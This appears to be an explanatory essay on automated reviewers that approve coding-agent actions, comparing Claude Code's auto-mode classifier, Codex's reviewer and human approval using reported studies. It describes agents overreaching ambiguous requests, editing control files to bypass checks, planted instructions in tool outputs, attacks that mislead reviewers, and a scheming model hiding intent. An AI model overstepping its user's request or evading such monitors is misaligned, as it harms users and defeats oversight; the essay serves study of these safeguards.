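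OpenAI and Anthropic have built separate models to decide whether to approve an agent's actions, because people stop reading the requests. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), when an agent interrupts OpenAI's users too often, they turn off the limits altogether, write rules that permit almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. The paper also says the working agent can't take over the decision, because its training to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

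Fixed rules are enough if someone can write down in advance what the user would permit. That is hard for a request like "clean up old branches", which may or may not include the branches on a shared server. Human approval depends on the person reading the approval request and understanding what the action would do. A reviewing model has to miss fewer dangers than the person it replaces, and attackers must not be able to mislead it reliably.

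Bhattarai and Vu want a guarantee from an approver, whereas Anthropic argues that its classifier doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable. Accountability is a reason to prefer human approvers, because nobody can hold a classifier to account. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to settle who is accountable when an agent acts.

### How closely people read

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic reported 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who judges every request correctly will still approve 99.9% of them.

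An experiment in the August report gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model approves actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

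The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly also get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the number of dangerous commands getting through only from 116 to 110. A second approver that rarely refuses anything adds little, even if its mistakes are quite unlike the first's.

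These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went further than the user wanted. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of those seven. Eighteen decisions are unlikely to tire anyone, and people probably look harder when more than a third of the requests are bad. Most developers face something closer to Anthropic's experiment, which had a single bad request among dozens of routine ones.

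Developers' own accounts fall between these results. Of the 107 respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Since people tend to overrate their own diligence, developers are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

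Impatient users also weaken fixed rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that begins with "python". An allowlist that a developer writes in a hurry may therefore protect much less than the lists researchers test.

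### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Auto mode disables those very broad rules while it is on, so the commands they cover still reach the classifier. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, need its approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user approved it earlier. It also removes tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it.

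The classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's words and the tool outputs, it performed worse on examples of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

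In the first pass, the model answers yes or no for each action without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only flagged actions get a second pass, in which the model reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and missed dangers on 52 real overeager actions.

| Version | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
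|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes most of the wrong blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that didn't cause too many other errors.

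After a block, the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A separate filter scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

The classifier also checks the task whenever the agent delegates work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the agent's instructions as if they were a user's messages, so a task the user never wanted would later seem fully authorised.

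By August, Anthropic had started giving the classifier information about its surroundings, including which unsaved changes a command could discard and whether code leaving the machine is going to a public or private destination. Anthropic also designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

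### Why one test found 17% missed and another 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files, varying how explicit the wording was, how many targets it could match, and how much damage a mistake could do.

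A typical user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while the simulated cluster also contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. The ticket number, the owner and the part of the cluster determine which jobs the request covers, so the right answer for each action can be worked out by rule.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It blocked 22 of the 111 actions that stayed within the request, or 19.8%.

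Of the 115 missed actions, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. In these tests, the list of jobs or stored objects was one of those files, and the agent often edited it directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Anthropic relies on later review of such edits, which doesn't help much if the file controls a running system. Of the actions the classifier did check, it missed 64 of 91 dangerous ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

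Auto mode did worst when the user's request named a single target, missing 94.4% of the dangerous actions. It missed 77.6% for the broadest requests, although a different mix of tasks explains part of the gap. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to large batches instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. Checking ownership would require information from the tool outputs that Anthropic removes from the classifier's input.

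The reported miss rates for auto mode come from very different collections of dangerous actions.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions that somebody noticed | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August | Obvious dangers planted among prompts | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic | Synthetic attacks built to get through | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
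| Ji and colleagues | Actions just outside an ambiguous request | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic drew its 52 examples of overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the collection omits overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which makes both kinds of error more likely. They also counted file edits, which the classifier never judges. They attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a difference in workload and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

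Their test also has limits. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each prompt once, with simulated tools. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results describe auto mode as it was in April, and Anthropic has since changed it. Still, a maintainer who often gives the package agent vague instructions about shared resources should expect auto mode to miss more than Anthropic's figures suggest.

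### Codex's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Codex asks for approval only when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for developers, describes a setting in which a second agent answers those requests in the user's place. The setting doesn't enlarge the sandbox or turn on network access.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. It can therefore more easily find out where a job's name came from, but text planted in a tool's output can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

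The reviewer grades a request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, and may approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

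Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from March, which they compared with the users' own approvals. If tired users accept nearly everything, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some requests that they approved, so the other 0.9% aren't necessarily false denials.

Internal traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues used mainly synthetic cases to measure how often the reviewer missed them. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions resulting from planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, this rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says that most of these additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

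In adversarial tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never judges what happens inside the sandbox, so a scheming model could cause harm there. Such a model could also hide its intentions behind an innocent-looking request. OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse if the policy forbids it.

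### Who ran the tests

Both companies tested their own products, and both benefit if customers let agents run longer without supervision. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier, and improved it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

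Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's products against planted instructions. Each of 72 scenarios ran ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

This comparison is less informative because the models differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks without an approver. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without the reviewer, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for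 Claude Code's users, but wants more independent confirmation.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

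### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 requests reach an approver, and ten of them are dangerous. If the approver misses 17% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, it will on average miss 1.7 dangerous requests (10 × 0.17) and block about 40 safe ones (9,990 × 0.004).

| Approver and source of the rates | Dangers missed (of 10) | Safe requests blocked (of 9,990) |
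|---|---|---|
| Person: 1,053 testers, and 3% of ordinary prompts rejected | 8.6 | At most about 299 |
| Claude Code: March report | 1.7 | 40 |
| Claude Code: stress test | 8.1 | About 1,980 |
| Codex: synthetic overeager actions, and March requests | 1.0 | At most about 90 |

The example combines rates from different tests, so it doesn't show which approver is best. The person's 8.6 comes from obvious dangers in a staged study, while the limit of 299 comes from ordinary users, who may reject a safe command because they have changed their minds. Claude Code's 1.7 and 8.1 come from the same product doing different work. The figure of 90 for Codex counts every refusal in OpenAI's March sample as a mistake.

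At the March rates, Claude Code's classifier would block about 48 of the 10,000 requests, and 40 of those blocks would be wrong. The classifier rarely blocks a safe request, but safe requests are so common that these mistakes would outnumber its correct blocks. Dealing with the mistakes would still take much less time than reading every request, which would take a person almost 14 hours at five seconds each.

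A person could instead review only the about 858 requests that the classifier's first pass flags, nine of which would be dangerous. To match the model's second pass, the person would have to catch eight of those nine. Anthropic's testers would have caught one or two. Yan's participants, who refused about 60% of the bad requests, would have caught five or six.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction in March, describing auto mode as a large improvement for someone who has switched off all the checks but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reads every request. Even after the August study, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

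### What permission interfaces ask of people

People might catch more problems if the interface presented better questions. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents mostly let users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model they could barely inspect or control.

Some of the settings were also misleading. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" option selected. The browser's log marked the draft as not requiring approval. Codex disclosed more about its reviewer and let users turn it off, but not for individual tools. Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

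None of the 21 research proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies and deterministic enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others updated their policies from the user's past decisions but gave the user no way to reverse the update.

*Hedwig* (2026) also learns from past approvals. In its test, the system inferred that a simulated user who approved 95% of requests wanted fewer check-ins, though sensitive files still required one. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A system that learns from such approvals could remove the checks that the user had stopped reading.

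An interface could also give users fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The package agent might present a plan to fix the parser, add a test, install one library and open a pull request. The maintainer would make one decision instead of 30 and could more easily notice that the library has nothing to do with the fault.

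The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another solution, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see whether people would notice. A plan also limits the commands that follow only if a gate turns it into permissions. People may not want to make every decision at once. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than only at the end.

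Decisions can also be too general. One group in Yan's experiment wrote four standing rules before the simulated day began. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Most of the rules people chose were "ask", which left them to decide when the action came up. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cautions that this doesn't show that the rules made people more lenient, because the two groups were asked about different selections of actions. A plan for a known task may be easier to judge than a rule for tasks that haven't come up yet.

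Some limits are clear enough for a fixed rule to enforce without asking anyone. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, while 69.2% said they were less likely to approve it than other requests, so the decision on deletion probably has to depend on the file and the task.

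Salerno and colleagues also recommend that interfaces let users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. If the package agent asks to delete a test that keeps failing, the maintainer may object to that command or to removing the test by any means. With only an ordinary "deny" button, the maintainer can't indicate which, and the agent may try to disable the test another way.
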